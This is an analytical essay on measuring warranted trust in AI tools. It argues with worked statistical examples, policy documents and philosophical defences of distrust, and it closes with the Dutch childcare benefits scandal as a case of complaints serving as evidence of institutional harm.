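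Judging whether the tool treats people fairly requires comparing groups, so one patient's experience isn't enough here either. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing a model on large, realistic collections of cases from people of different races. But they note that fairness has several formal definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. For instance, the tool might send the same proportion of each group to the front of the queue and still make more mistakes about one group. The evaluator has to choose a definition before measuring fairness, and people in the affected community may choose a different one from the hospital.

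Trust can be too low on one contract and too high on another. Group B trusts the triage tool too little on accuracy, accepting it 10 points less often than it is right. But if most of group B's patients believe the tool is equally accurate for everyone, they trust it too much on fairness, since it is right 20 points less often for them than for group A.

### Small groups and wide margins

Dividing people into groups leaves fewer cases in each, and the most important measures use only some of those cases. Group B accepted 13% of its 30 wrong rankings, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 30%. Group A had only 10 wrong rankings, so its plausible range is about 49% to 94%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

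It is much less certain that the two calibration gaps are equal. With 100 cases in each group, the true gaps could differ by about 13 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 650 cases per group. If one community makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, the hospital would have to see about 13,000 patients to collect 650 cases from that community. The change test also has wide margins. Group A's measured acceptance fell by 3 points, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 8.

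These calculations assume that each case comes from a different person. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes an audit that compared errors in the confidence scores of deepfake detection software across demographic groups. The researchers had many video frames but only 70 people, and they warn that treating each frame as separate evidence would badly understate the uncertainty. The same applies to patients who visit a hospital repeatedly. If 20 patients supply five cases each, and each patient's decisions correlate with each other at 0.2, those 100 cases carry about as much information as 56 cases from different people.

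In a simulation, researchers can get more information from a small group by including extra wrong rankings, much as Villavicencio and colleagues made half of their chatbot's answers wrong. But the researchers must tell participants that the tool will be wrong more often than usual, or they will be scoring people on information they withheld. Combining data from several hospitals also helps if the hospitals treat the community similarly. If one serves group B well and another serves it badly, their combined accuracy will be misleading for patients at both.

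## Whether evaluation should aim at warranted trust

Measuring warranted trust takes much more work than counting how many patients accept a tool. A hospital needs clinicians to decide which rankings were right, hundreds of cases from each community, and some way to see whether trust changes when the tool does. The argument for doing this work runs as follows:

1. Accepting a system benefits people only when the system serves them.
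2. Systems serve some groups better than others.
3. Raw trust can't reveal which groups a system serves badly.
4. If funders and regulators judge institutions on acceptance, the institutions will work on persuasion.
5. Evaluators can assess trustworthiness well enough to use it as the standard.
6. Therefore evaluation should aim at warranted trust.

None of the five premises is safe exactly as it stands, though some are easy to repair.

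### When refusing a good tool costs lives

People who want to raise trust in AI are usually concerned that people refuse good tools. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) that low trust slows the spread of systems that work, so people miss out on their benefits. It compares AI to genetically modified crops, which could help to reduce malnutrition but still have a small market in many countries because the public dislikes them.

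Research on medical mistrust suggests that it can lead to deaths. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which people decide whether to seek care by weighing its expected benefit, its expected cost and how they think staff will treat them. Trust affects all three, so a patient who distrusts a hospital's AI might avoid the hospital as well as the software.

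Suppose that 50 people in a community have an early cancer. Ordinary screening finds 60% of such cancers and a new AI tool finds 80%. If 60% of people accept the tool and the rest have ordinary screening, the hospital finds 36 of the cancers. If a campaign raises acceptance to 80%, the hospital finds 38. An honest campaign with this result would be hard to object to. But if the developers trained the tool on other populations and it finds only 50% of this community's cancers, the same campaign reduces the number found from 27 to 26.

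The example supports the first premise but also shows that "serves them" has to mean "serves them better than the alternative", not "serves them as well as everyone else". If the tool found 70% of this community's cancers and 90% of other people's, members of the community would have a serious complaint about fairness, but each of them would still do better to accept the tool. The Tony Blair Institute similarly proposes testing whether a system improves on an imperfect status quo.

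Some benefits also depend on how many people take part. Software that looks for outbreaks in patients' records could miss one in a community that withholds its records. Sagona and colleagues note that AI systems depend on the diversity and completeness of their data, so if a community avoids a tool, later versions may serve it even worse. Accepting a poor tool now could therefore help the community later, which the first premise seems to rule out.

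However, a hospital that asks people to put up with a worse tool so that its developers can learn from them is asking them to be research subjects. They may be willing, but they can give informed consent only if the hospital tells them that the tool doesn't yet work well for people like them, which should lower their trust in it. The hospital needs their participation, which doesn't require them to trust the tool more.

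Another argument for encouraging use is that people come to trust AI by trying it. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey of 3,727 UK adults, 26% of people who used generative AI every week saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who never used it. The survey can't show whether use reduced people's worries or whether less worried people used AI more. Even if use reduces worry, a benefit claimant who has a good experience with a chatbot learns very little from it about the software that decides whether to stop her payments.

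### Governments that want more trust

Several governments now say they need more public trust. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada (2026) calls trust "the north star of this strategy". It reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It describes low trust and low AI literacy as "the binding constraints", and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

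As evidence of the problem, the Canadian government cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. The ranking measures only how much people trust AI, so it would look the same whether Canadians trusted AI too little or people in the other countries trusted it too much.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, includes "Enable AI Adoption" among its goals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *White House releases AI Action Plan, looks to speed adoption in healthcare*, the plan describes health care as especially slow to adopt AI, partly because of "distrust or lack of understanding", and recommends a "try-first" approach. The American Medical Association agreed that a lack of public and professional trust can significantly hinder adoption, and asked for AI in health care to be transparent and equitable. The AI company Anthropic welcomed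 the plan's focus on "accelerating AI infrastructure and federal adoption" in a statement that the White House reproduced in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made "governance and risk management for public trust" the first of five pillars in its AI strategy. In December 2025, JD Supra reports, it asked the public for information on "Accelerating the Adoption and Use" of AI in clinical care. In *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, the Scottish Government plans a nationwide programme to listen to people's concerns and "develop solutions that ensure public trust and confidence", and another to increase adoption by businesses.

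Few of these organisations ask for blind trust. The Tony Blair Institute wants trust to speed up adoption, and an Oxford Internet Institute notice about its paper refers to "the trust needed for the government's growth agenda". Yet the paper calls for "justified trust" and warns that marketing and persuasion alone can't produce it. An advocate of warranted trust could agree with most of that, but would disagree with a government that cared mainly about adoption if a trial found that a tool worked badly for one community. Low uptake in that community would be good for the people who avoided the tool, but it would leave the government further from its adoption target.

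### Raw trust as monitoring data

Plenty of evidence supports the premise that systems serve groups unequally. One American algorithm, for example, predicted the cost of patients' care when hospitals needed to know how ill the patients were. Inequality isn't inevitable, since Sagona and colleagues point out that changing what that algorithm predicts can reduce its bias. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that evaluators can't assume equal service without checking. Even if a system did serve everyone equally, a high trust score wouldn't show whether it served them well.

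Almost everyone may accept a system's decisions even when the system is very bad. Sagona and colleagues describe a lawsuit by the families of two elderly patients against the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The families allege that the company denied care using an AI tool with a 90% error rate, and kept using it because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If they are right, nearly all policyholders went along with decisions from a tool that was usually wrong, and an evaluation that counted acceptance would have rated the tool highly.

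Measuring raw trust can still be useful, by showing what people doubt most and least. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six aims when using AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that AI would make services better suited to people's needs, but only 35% that it would treat people fairly and 32% that it would protect their personal information. A government that responded to public scepticism by promising better-tailored services would be addressing one of the things people doubt least.

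The survey also shows where to look more closely. On average, 35% of people weren't confident about any of the six aims, compared with 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination. The OECD recommends using such surveys to complement measures of what systems actually do, which is sensible.

A hospital could use acceptance in the same way. If group B's acceptance of the triage tool fell from 60% to 45% in the month after a software update, the hospital would have good reason to check the tool immediately, though the fall wouldn't prove that the update had made it worse. The figure is a useful warning only while nobody has an incentive to change it directly. If managers earned bonuses for high acceptance, they could hide such a fall by making it harder to ask for a nurse.

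Even careful organisations can treat distrust as the problem. The OECD lists "public resistance" among five types of risk from AI in government, alongside ethical failures and the exclusion of people without digital skills. Yet it also cites the algorithm that helped the Dutch government wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud. Resisting that system would have protected those families if they had been able to do so.

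### NIST's attempt to measure users' trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards companies and governments widely follow, once proposed measuring users' trust separately from trustworthiness. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft report for NIST, outlined an equation for how much a user trusts an AI system. It combines the user's general tendency to trust AI with how trustworthy the system seems to them. How trustworthy it seems depends on their experience of using it and their judgement of technical qualities such as accuracy. For each quality, the user judges how much it matters for the task and whether the system has enough of it.

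The system's real accuracy affects the result only through the user's perception of it. If a patient believes a diagnostic tool is accurate enough, the equation gives the same level of trust whether the tool is right 95% of the time or 50%. One reason Stanton and Jensen gave for studying perceptions is that meeting a system's technical requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption of AI".

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, criticised the draft in *Standard Evasions*, an essay in Real Life. Keyes objected that if mistrust comes from users' characteristics and perceptions, developers need only change an algorithm in ways that alter how users see it. The model also covers only one person choosing to use one system, so it leaves out the companies behind the system and everyone who has no choice. Keyes described such people as "not trusting but trapped". For example,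 a worker whose employer tracks her with software may keep using it because she needs the job.

Keyes and two colleagues interviewed transgender people about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The interviewees generally believed that the assistants worked, but they worried about what Apple and Amazon wanted from them. Keyes considers such systems "untrustworthy because they work", since a more reliable assistant is also better at collecting personal information. Improving an assistant's reliability would raise its score under NIST's approach but give the interviewees more reason to worry.

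Some of this criticism is unfair to NIST. Stanton and Jensen presented research on users' trust as an addition to work on building trustworthy systems, and they warned that people who trust too much will be taken advantage of. NIST also planned a separate score for technical trustworthiness, according to IAPP's *NIST seeks to quantify user trust in AI* (2021). Evaluators need to measure perceptions separately to find out how far they differ from reality. But they then have to make that comparison, and include the operator in it as well as the software. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, and its notice gave no reason, so we can't assume that the critics persuaded it.

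### Do trust targets encourage persuasion?

Nobody seems to have compared institutions that had targets for trust or acceptance with similar institutions that didn't. The claim that such targets lead to persuasion therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, which is plausible but untested. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI companies market their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their mistakes. Everett and colleagues warn that developers can easily use research on what makes people trust AI to make systems more trusted without making them more trustworthy. They add that a developer could misuse a "trustworthy AI" label much as a polluting company misuses a green one.

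But there is some evidence that wanting more trust can lead a government to protect people better. To build trust, the Government of Canada plans new privacy and online safety laws, a certification programme, and $50 million for its AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate AI models openly. In HHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department's work on public trust includes listing its uses of AI and managing their risks. These are only plans, however, and if trust rose before the new protections took effect, a government that cared only about trust would have no further reason to pay for them.

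A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that an acceptance target gives an institution the same credit for persuading people as for serving them better. Suppose the hospital could raise group B's acceptance from 60% to 80% by spending either $50,000 on advertising or $500,000 on making the tool more accurate for group B. If a regulator looks only at acceptance, the target gives the hospital no reason to spend the extra $450,000, though it might do so anyway because its staff care about their patients or its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The argument for warranted trust works with this weaker premise, so it doesn't need to predict that every institution will behave cynically.

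Institutions could also game a target for warranted trust. A hospital might hire a lenient auditor, or ask its auditor to check only the promises the hospital already keeps. Whether such gaming would make the target worthless depends on how well an outsider can assess trustworthiness.

### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but we can infer very little from that about whether they made a good decision. They could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked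 someone more experienced.

According to Benk and Sokol, calibration makes three assumptions that often fail:

- **Someone knows the right answers.** We can measure which path is shorter, but nobody could have known which one would avoid an injury.
- **The reference point is stable.** An AI system can change what a person believes or wants, and so change the standard by which she judges its advice.
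- **The decision has a fixed frame.** The goals, the options and the possible outcomes must all be known in advance, so that the only remaining question is whether to follow the AI.

Decision theorists call a problem that meets these conditions a "small world", and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful there. In a "large world", the possible outcomes are partly unknown and people may still be working out what they want. Benk and Sokol think many experiments on AI advice have turned large-world problems into artificial small-world ones so that researchers could score the answers. They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method of comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, which they say works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about.

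Benk and Sokol would prefer AI that helps people at earlier stages of a decision, for example by clarifying their goals or helping them decide whether to delegate the choice. Evaluators would then have to judge how well people reached a decision, whatever its outcome. They admit that this is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

Emergency triage is fairly close to a small world, since the options are few and clinicians can review a case afterwards. But a woman with advanced cancer might ask an AI assistant to help her decide whether to have more chemotherapy. She may at first want to live as long as possible and later prefer more time at home, and the assistant may have contributed to that change. No reviewer can mark her choice right or wrong, so an evaluator can't calculate a calibration gap for it.

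The evaluator can still check some of what she trusts the assistant to do: report survival figures accurately, mention palliative care, keep the conversation private and not favour treatments that earn the hospital more money. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) proposes gathering such evidence from an assistant's design, its developer's practices and third-party oversight. All six authors worked at Google, which develops such assistants, but their standard is demanding. They argue that users' trust is justified only if the developer is competent and its interests align with the users'.

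This answers only part of Benk and Sokol's objection. The hiker's tool fulfilled its contract to find the shorter path, but nobody had thought to ask it about shelter. Any list of contracts will leave something out, and an assistant could fulfill every contract on the list without helping the woman decide well.

Even in small worlds, communities with a history of institutional harm face a further problem, because the institution often supplies the answers that evaluators treat as correct. Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will commit another crime, and checks the predictions against later arrests. Arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes, so the software could match the arrest records perfectly and still be wrong about many people in a heavily policed neighbourhood. A calibration study that used those records would then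 classify residents who distrusted the software as mistaken. To avoid this, evaluators need a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on the institutions' conduct, and sometimes there isn't one.

### Who chooses the contract

Whoever chooses the contract can often determine whether a system passes. A voice assistant may be trustworthy to the contract "answer my questions" but untrustworthy to the contract "don't use what I tell you to sell me things". Apple or Amazon could choose the first contract and report that users who distrust its assistant are badly calibrated.

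One reply is that the people a system affects should help set the contract. The Tony Blair Institute thinks public participation in choosing and designing uses of AI would help build trust. The Government of Canada goes further for Indigenous peoples, promising to support their self-determination over how AI is built and used in Indigenous contexts. Self-determination would give communities control, whereas consultation may only let them comment.

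Many people doubt that their comments would matter. Only 32% of people in the OECD's survey thought their government would be likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. If the people who most distrust a hospital expect it to ignore them, they probably won't take part, leaving the hospital to draw up its contract with the patients who trust it most.

People within a community also disagree. The residents whom Baseman and colleagues interviewed were divided over whether mistrust of doctors was justified, so a single representative could not have spoken for all of them. Different communities' demands may also conflict, because moving one group up an emergency queue moves somebody else down. Participation doesn't settle such conflicts, so someone still has to decide, possibly a court or ministry that has its own history with the people concerned.

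Consultation can become a form of persuasion. The Scottish Government wants its engagement programme to produce solutions that ensure public trust. Listening to people's concerns is a good start, but organisers who must increase trust will find it awkward when a community's considered answer is "don't use this here". Participation gives people real influence over the contract only if that answer can decide the outcome.

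These objections are weaker against measurement than against decisions about whether to use a system. A hospital has to choose one triage policy, but an evaluator can check several contracts and publish a separate result for each. The evaluator could start with legal duties, such as protecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, and add whatever contracts affected groups propose, including ones that other groups don't care about. A patient could look up the results that matter to her without needing her neighbours to agree. This wouldn't resolve the conflicts over the queue, but it would stop the hospital from reporting only on the contracts it already keeps.

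### Why trust still needs measuring

Someone could accept all this and conclude that evaluators should assess trustworthiness and ignore trust. Everett and colleagues think it matters more that AI is trustworthy than that people trust it. Sagona and colleagues expect people to trust AI systems that are safe, fair, private, transparent and accountable. If people always did, evaluators would not need to measure trust separately.

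But trust doesn't always follow. In Central Africa, mistrust of medicine seems to have outlasted the forced injections by decades. In the cancer example, the screening tool might pass every audit while the hospital missed two cancers that it could have found if more people had accepted the tool. People can also keep accepting a tool that has become worse. An audit of the tool alone would reveal neither mistake.

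Another alternative is to make trust less necessary. Manzini and colleagues describe a philosophical view that people shouldn't have to trust organisations whose interests may conflict with theirs, and should instead have guarantees such as laws and professional rules. This view is attractive for people who can't refuse a system. However, a guarantee reassures people only if they trust whoever enforces it, and it was a government health service that ran the Tuskegee study.

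A hospital can improve its tool and let outsiders examine it, but it can't make people believe what the outsiders find. If a regulator penalised the hospital whenever trust stayed low, the hospital would again have a reason to prefer persuasion. The regulator should therefore hold the hospital responsible for what the hospital controls.

These objections limit the conclusion to cases where evaluators can check a contract for each group using evidence that the operator doesn't control. In those cases, evaluators should judge the operator on whether it keeps the contract and gives people credible evidence of how well it does so. They should also measure whether people's trust responds to that evidence, but they shouldn't reward the operator for a higher trust score. When a decision has no right answer, evaluators can still check conduct such as honesty and privacy protection, but they have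 no basis for telling people that they trust the AI too much or too little overall.

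## Distrust as evidence for holding institutions to account

A hospital can choose its own auditors and write its own survey questions, but it has little control over what patients tell one another about it. Patients' distrust could therefore help outsiders judge whether the hospital keeps its contracts. Several philosophers and computer scientists have defended distrust, for different reasons. Some think it reveals harm, while others think it protects people even when it reveals nothing.

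### Why one person's distrust can be as reasonable as another's trust

In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue that the experts who write official standards for trustworthy AI see AI's benefits clearly but know its harms mostly in the abstract, and that the standards reflect this outlook. They ask whether one person's distrust of a system might be as justified as another's trust in it, which would make trustworthiness at least partly subjective.

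Two people can believe the same error rate and both be right to make different choices, because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a benefits agency offers automatic processing that pays claimants two weeks sooner, which is worth about $50 to each of them, but wrongly stops 2% of payments. A claimant with savings would lose perhaps $200 if her payment were stopped, so her expected loss is $4 and she should accept the offer. A claimant without savings might lose her home, at a cost of $10,000, so her expected loss is $200 and she should refuse.

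This supports the claim that better-off people can more easily bear the risk of trusting, but it doesn't make trustworthiness subjective. It is a fact about the agency that its service is good enough for the first claimant and not for the second. Knowles and colleagues get most of what they want if trustworthiness varies from person to person. Full subjectivity would harm their case, because if a system were untrustworthy whenever someone distrusted it, distrust could never be mistaken and so could not be evidence of anything.

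Knowles and colleagues also argue that institutions use AI to separate people who deserve help from people who don't. They draw on the sociologist Herbert Gans, who described in 1994 how the idea of an "undeserving poor" serves better-off people, for example by giving them someone to blame for social problems. Software that supposedly finds fraudsters and criminals can make low-risk people feel safer and make the punishment of everyone else look objective, even if nobody intends harm. One of their examples is SyRI, which the Dutch government used to search its databases for possible benefit fraud in deprived neighbourhoods.

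They call the resulting distrust "intersectional" because people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face harms that none of those groups faces alone. The American stereotype of the "welfare queen", for instance, combines prejudices about race, sex and poverty, and is applied particularly to poor Black mothers. On this view, people who have experienced a callous institution have reason to distrust the AI it uses, even if biased AI has never harmed them, because the software will help the institution do what it already does.

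That argument is persuasive when the software serves the institution's existing aims, but less so when the institution adopts software to correct its own past conduct, as a health system would if it replaced an algorithm that predicts cost with one that predicts illness. Knowles and colleagues describe their account as speculative and leave it to later research to determine how many people hold such attitudes.

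### Risk, danger and healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. They build on Luhmann's distinction between the risk an official takes by adopting a scoring system and the danger to the people it scores.

A danger can become a risk when people gain some means of protecting themselves. In Luhmann's example, getting wet was a danger before umbrellas existed, but someone who now leaves her umbrella at home takes a risk. A benefits agency could similarly give claimants a means of protection by letting them refuse automatic processing or appeal against its results.

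The umbrella example also shows how an institution could abuse this idea, because people tend to blame someone who gets wet for not bringing an umbrella. If an agency gives claimants two weeks to appeal, and the notice is in a language some of them read badly, the agency can tell anyone who misses the deadline that she accepted the decision. These claimants still face a danger, even if the agency calls it something else.

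Paaßen and colleagues add that people can distrust one thing only by trusting something else. A doctor may distrust an AI diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease. Someone with no medical or technical knowledge may draw on experience of discrimination, or on news reports about biased software. White people for whom a system works well may never notice how much they trust it. So the value of distrust as evidence depends on its basis, and people who have no relevant basis for it may have only a vague unease.

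### Communities without good grounds for trust

A community may also distrust a sound system because nobody has given its members good reason to trust it. *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms* (Grasswick, 2018) argues that this can itself be an injustice. Marginalised communities suffer what Grasswick calls "epistemic trust injustices" when scientists produce powerful knowledge in isolation from them and the social conditions for responsible trust are missing. People trust irresponsibly if they ignore the evidence or don't look for any, and how much evidence they should seek depends on what is at stake.

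Suppose the hospital's triage tool ranks patients from two communities equally well. Many people in the first community have relatives on the hospital's staff who can explain how it tested the tool, but hardly anyone in the second does. Patients in the second community must either give up faster care or trust the tool blindly. On Grasswick's account, the hospital has failed them even though the tool works, so an evaluator who audits the tool and dismisses their distrust as an error overlooks a failure the hospital ought to fix.

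Grasswick cites a report that Native Americans became wary of genetic research after the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, sued over what researchers had done with members' blood samples. Even if later geneticists had honest plans, they would still have needed to show this to people who had good reason to doubt it and few ways to check.

### Distrust as a check on power

Krishnamurthy defends distrust for its political effects. Matthes (2015) explains in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust* that Krishnamurthy defines distrust as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act as justice requires. Her model is Martin Luther King, whose distrust of well-meaning but passive white moderates led him and his supporters to organise protests instead of waiting. Krishnamurthy compares distrust to the checks and balances that James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, wanted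 to protect against tyranny.

Matthes agrees that distrust can have this effect but doubts that a belief is enough to produce it. Someone might be sure that an institution is unjust but keep relying on it and become apathetic. He would therefore add Hawley's condition that the person doesn't rely on the institution, and perhaps also require resentment. Hawley's condition excludes people who have no alternative, whereas a claimant can resent an agency she can't avoid.

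Matthes also thinks that distrust matters even when it prevents nothing. Like distrust, police brutality helped provoke political action during the civil rights movement, so if distrust were valuable only for its consequences, it would have the same kind of value as the brutality. He argues that keeping a watchful eye on elected representatives is part of what democracy is.

This democratic defence doesn't require distrust to be accurate. Citizens can reasonably ask how an agency's software works even when there is no sign of a fault, and an honest agency should answer them. But if they want the agency to suspend software that benefits other people, they need some evidence that it does harm.

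D'Cruz is more worried about the damage distrust can do. It can insult people who have done nothing wrong. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote of looking over his shoulder for whatever had alarmed a white passer-by, then realising that the passer-by was afraid of him. Distrust also perpetuates itself, because a distrustful person may read even a kind act as a trick, and it can make people less trustworthy by taking away their chance to prove themselves.

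In that example, a member of a more powerful group distrusts a member of a less powerful one. Blog of the APA's *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability* (2023) separates such distrust "from the top" from distrust "from the bottom", and treats the latter as a justified reaction to a history of subjugation. The consequences also differ. A patient who wrongly distrusts a hospital may hurt a nurse's feelings and miss good care, whereas an agency that wrongly distrusts a claimant can take away her income. But a person's social position doesn't settle whether she is right about a particular system.

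### How strong is the signal?

Knowles and colleagues write that distrust "signals a social justice issue that needs attending to". Researchers can test this claim by comparing how common distrust is when a system harms a community and when it doesn't. If distrust is equally common in both cases, it isn't evidence that the system is harmful.

Suppose hospitals introduce one AI tool in each of 100 communities, and 20 of the tools do harm. General distrust of the hospital is widespread in 80% of the communities with harmful tools and 40% of those with harmless ones. A specific complaint, such as "the tool keeps sending people with sickle cell pain to the back of the queue", appears in 50% of the communities with harmful tools and 5% of those with harmless ones.

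| What the hospital hears | Harmful tools (20) | Harmless tools (80) | Chance that the tool is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General distrust | 16 | 32 | 16 ÷ 48 = 33% |
| A specific complaint | 10 | 4 | 10 ÷ 14 = 71% |
| No specific complaint | 10 | 76 | 10 ÷ 86 = 12% |

General distrust is a more common response to a harmful tool than a specific complaint, but it is weaker evidence of harm because it is also common when the tool is harmless. General distrust is twice as likely when the tool is harmful as when it is harmless (80 ÷ 40), and a specific complaint is ten times as likely (50 ÷ 5). The odds of harm start at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by these ratios gives odds of 2 to 4 after general distrust and 10 to 4 after a specific complaint.

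The hospital can't multiply the odds by both ratios if the people who complain are the same people who distrust it, because that would count much of the same evidence twice. For the same reason, a second complaint adds a lot only if it has a separate source. Two patients who each noticed the problem for themselves would raise the chance of harm to 96%. If the second patient repeated what the first had told her, the chance would stay at 71%.

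These rates are invented, but researchers could measure real ones. They could list past deployments, record what people said about each at the time, and ask reviewers who haven't seen the complaints to decide which deployments did harm. The reviewers would have to examine some deployments that nobody complained about. If they checked only the 14 that drew specific complaints, they would find 10 of the 20 harmful tools and wrongly conclude that people complain about every harmful tool.

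### Old distrust and silence

Distrust left over from earlier harm is weaker evidence that a new tool is harmful. Suppose a hospital once experimented on a community without consent, and people there now distrust 90% of the hospital's harmful tools and 85% of its harmless ones. If 20% of the tools are harmful, learning that people distrust a particular tool raises the chance that it is harmful only to 21%. The people may have excellent reasons for distrust, but they would have felt much the same about any tool the hospital introduced.

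Distrust of a hospital can easily spread to its new software. D'Cruz, drawing on Karen Jones's work, adds that distrust can outlast the belief behind it, so someone can accept that a doctor is honest and still feel anxious about depending on him.

The earlier harm is still relevant because a hospital that has mistreated a community may be more likely to do so again. If the chance of harm from its tools starts at 40%, a specific complaint raises it to 87%. But an evaluator who has already taken the hospital's record into account shouldn't raise the figure again just because people remember that record. The distrust can still be evidence for an outsider who doesn't know the record, since it may be how she learns about it.

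Silence is even easier to misread. With the original rates, the absence of a specific complaint lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 12%. If four out of five communities that would have complained are too frightened to do so, or think it pointless, complaints appear in only 10% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. A complaint still raises the chance of harm to 71%, because it is still ten times as likely in a harmful case, but silence lowers the chance only to about 19%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

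People also have ordinary reasons to stay quiet. D'Cruz notes that we often hide distrust from those we have to keep dealing with, because showing it can insult or alienate them. A patient who has just one hospital nearby may smile at the nurse and complain only to her own sister.

Complaints are least reliable when people most fear the institutions that treat them worst. If fear cut the complaint rate for harmful tools from 50% to 5% but left the rate for harmless tools at 5%, complaints would not help distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones. A regulator who ranked hospitals by number of complaints might then give the best rating to the hospital that patients feared most.

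### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefit of several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, many of them from migrant families. It suspected fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefit, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. The parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained that the authority wouldn't tell them what they had done wrong and ignored documents they had sent.

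A parent who had committed fraud would also have protested her innocence, so the protests alone were weak evidence. The complaint that the authority refused to explain itself was much stronger evidence, because anyone could have checked it by reading the letters. The authority still rejected the parents' objections. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit from parents even if they lacked proof of payment for only a small part of their costs.

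Some officials did take the parents seriously. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the Eindhoven parents. They didn't follow her advice, which the public learned of only in 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017.

Official findings about the software came even later, in July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority concluded that a system for selecting risky benefit applications had used whether the applicant was a Dutch national as one of its indicators. The authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

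The parents' complaints were good evidence of harm but poor evidence of its cause. The Eindhoven cases came from a fraud team's investigation of the childminding agency, so those parents were not reporting a fault in the risk model, and most could not have known it existed. Investigators learned about the model because the complaints eventually led them to examine how the authority chose its targets. A hospital that rejects a complaint because the patient has the wrong theory about the software may overlook a real injury.

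*Humble Machines* attributes public distrust to designers who try hard to avoid trusting the wrong people but give too little weight to the less tangible harm of distrusting the right ones. The affair also fits this explanation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and software flags 80 of them along with 5% of the honest claimants. It will flag 495 honest people, so 86% of those flagged will be innocent. An agency that counted only the money it recovered from the 80 might think the system was working well.

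Compensation has been slow but large. In a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the government reported that it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, eleven years after the Eindhoven parents lost their benefit. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government said that about 60% of recognised victims had received the minimum of €30,000 and the rest more. The average was about €40,400 and the total more than €1.7 billion. These figures imply that the government recognised roughly 42,000 parents, or six in ten applicants.

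The government also cancelled public debts and paid off private arrears for parents whose debt problems began during the affair. According to answers on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication site, it had nearly finished both tasks by late 2025, and families that had used every scheme except compensation for additional damage had received an average of about €117,500 in money and support. The finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) describes further schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

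In March 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) was still reporting to parliament on compensation for additional damage and on giving parents their files. In questions published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, members of parliament gave the end of 2027 as the intended finish for this work. They had also begun to ask whether some parents had received too much, after a Council of State ruling and reports in the newspaper NRC, as a later letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen acknowledges.

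The government says it wants to restore its relationship with the parents. Repaying a parent what she is owed doesn't show her that the tax authority would treat her differently next time. Seeing her file might help, because she could compare what officials told her with what they wrote about her. Grasswick thinks responsible trust requires this sort of evidence.

### What an institution owes in response

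The difference between 33% and 71% gives an institution a practical reason to start by recording why people distrust it. A hospital that records only "patient declined" loses the most useful part of the evidence, the patient's reason. Making the AI more accurate would not address the concerns of someone who distrusts the hospital or, as Knowles and colleagues note, has a moral objection to the practice.

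The institution should then investigate, and even fairly weak evidence is enough to justify this. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and, if the tool is harmful, has an 80% chance of preventing harm worth $500,000. Investigating is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is harmful is above 5% ($20,000 ÷ (80% × $500,000)). The hospital should therefore investigate even a tool that nobody has complained about, since the chance that such a tool is harmful was 12%. If it can't investigate everything at once, complaints can help it decide where to begin. Someone other than the operator should investigate. The Dutch tax authority, for example, spent years reviewing its own decisions and found little wrong.

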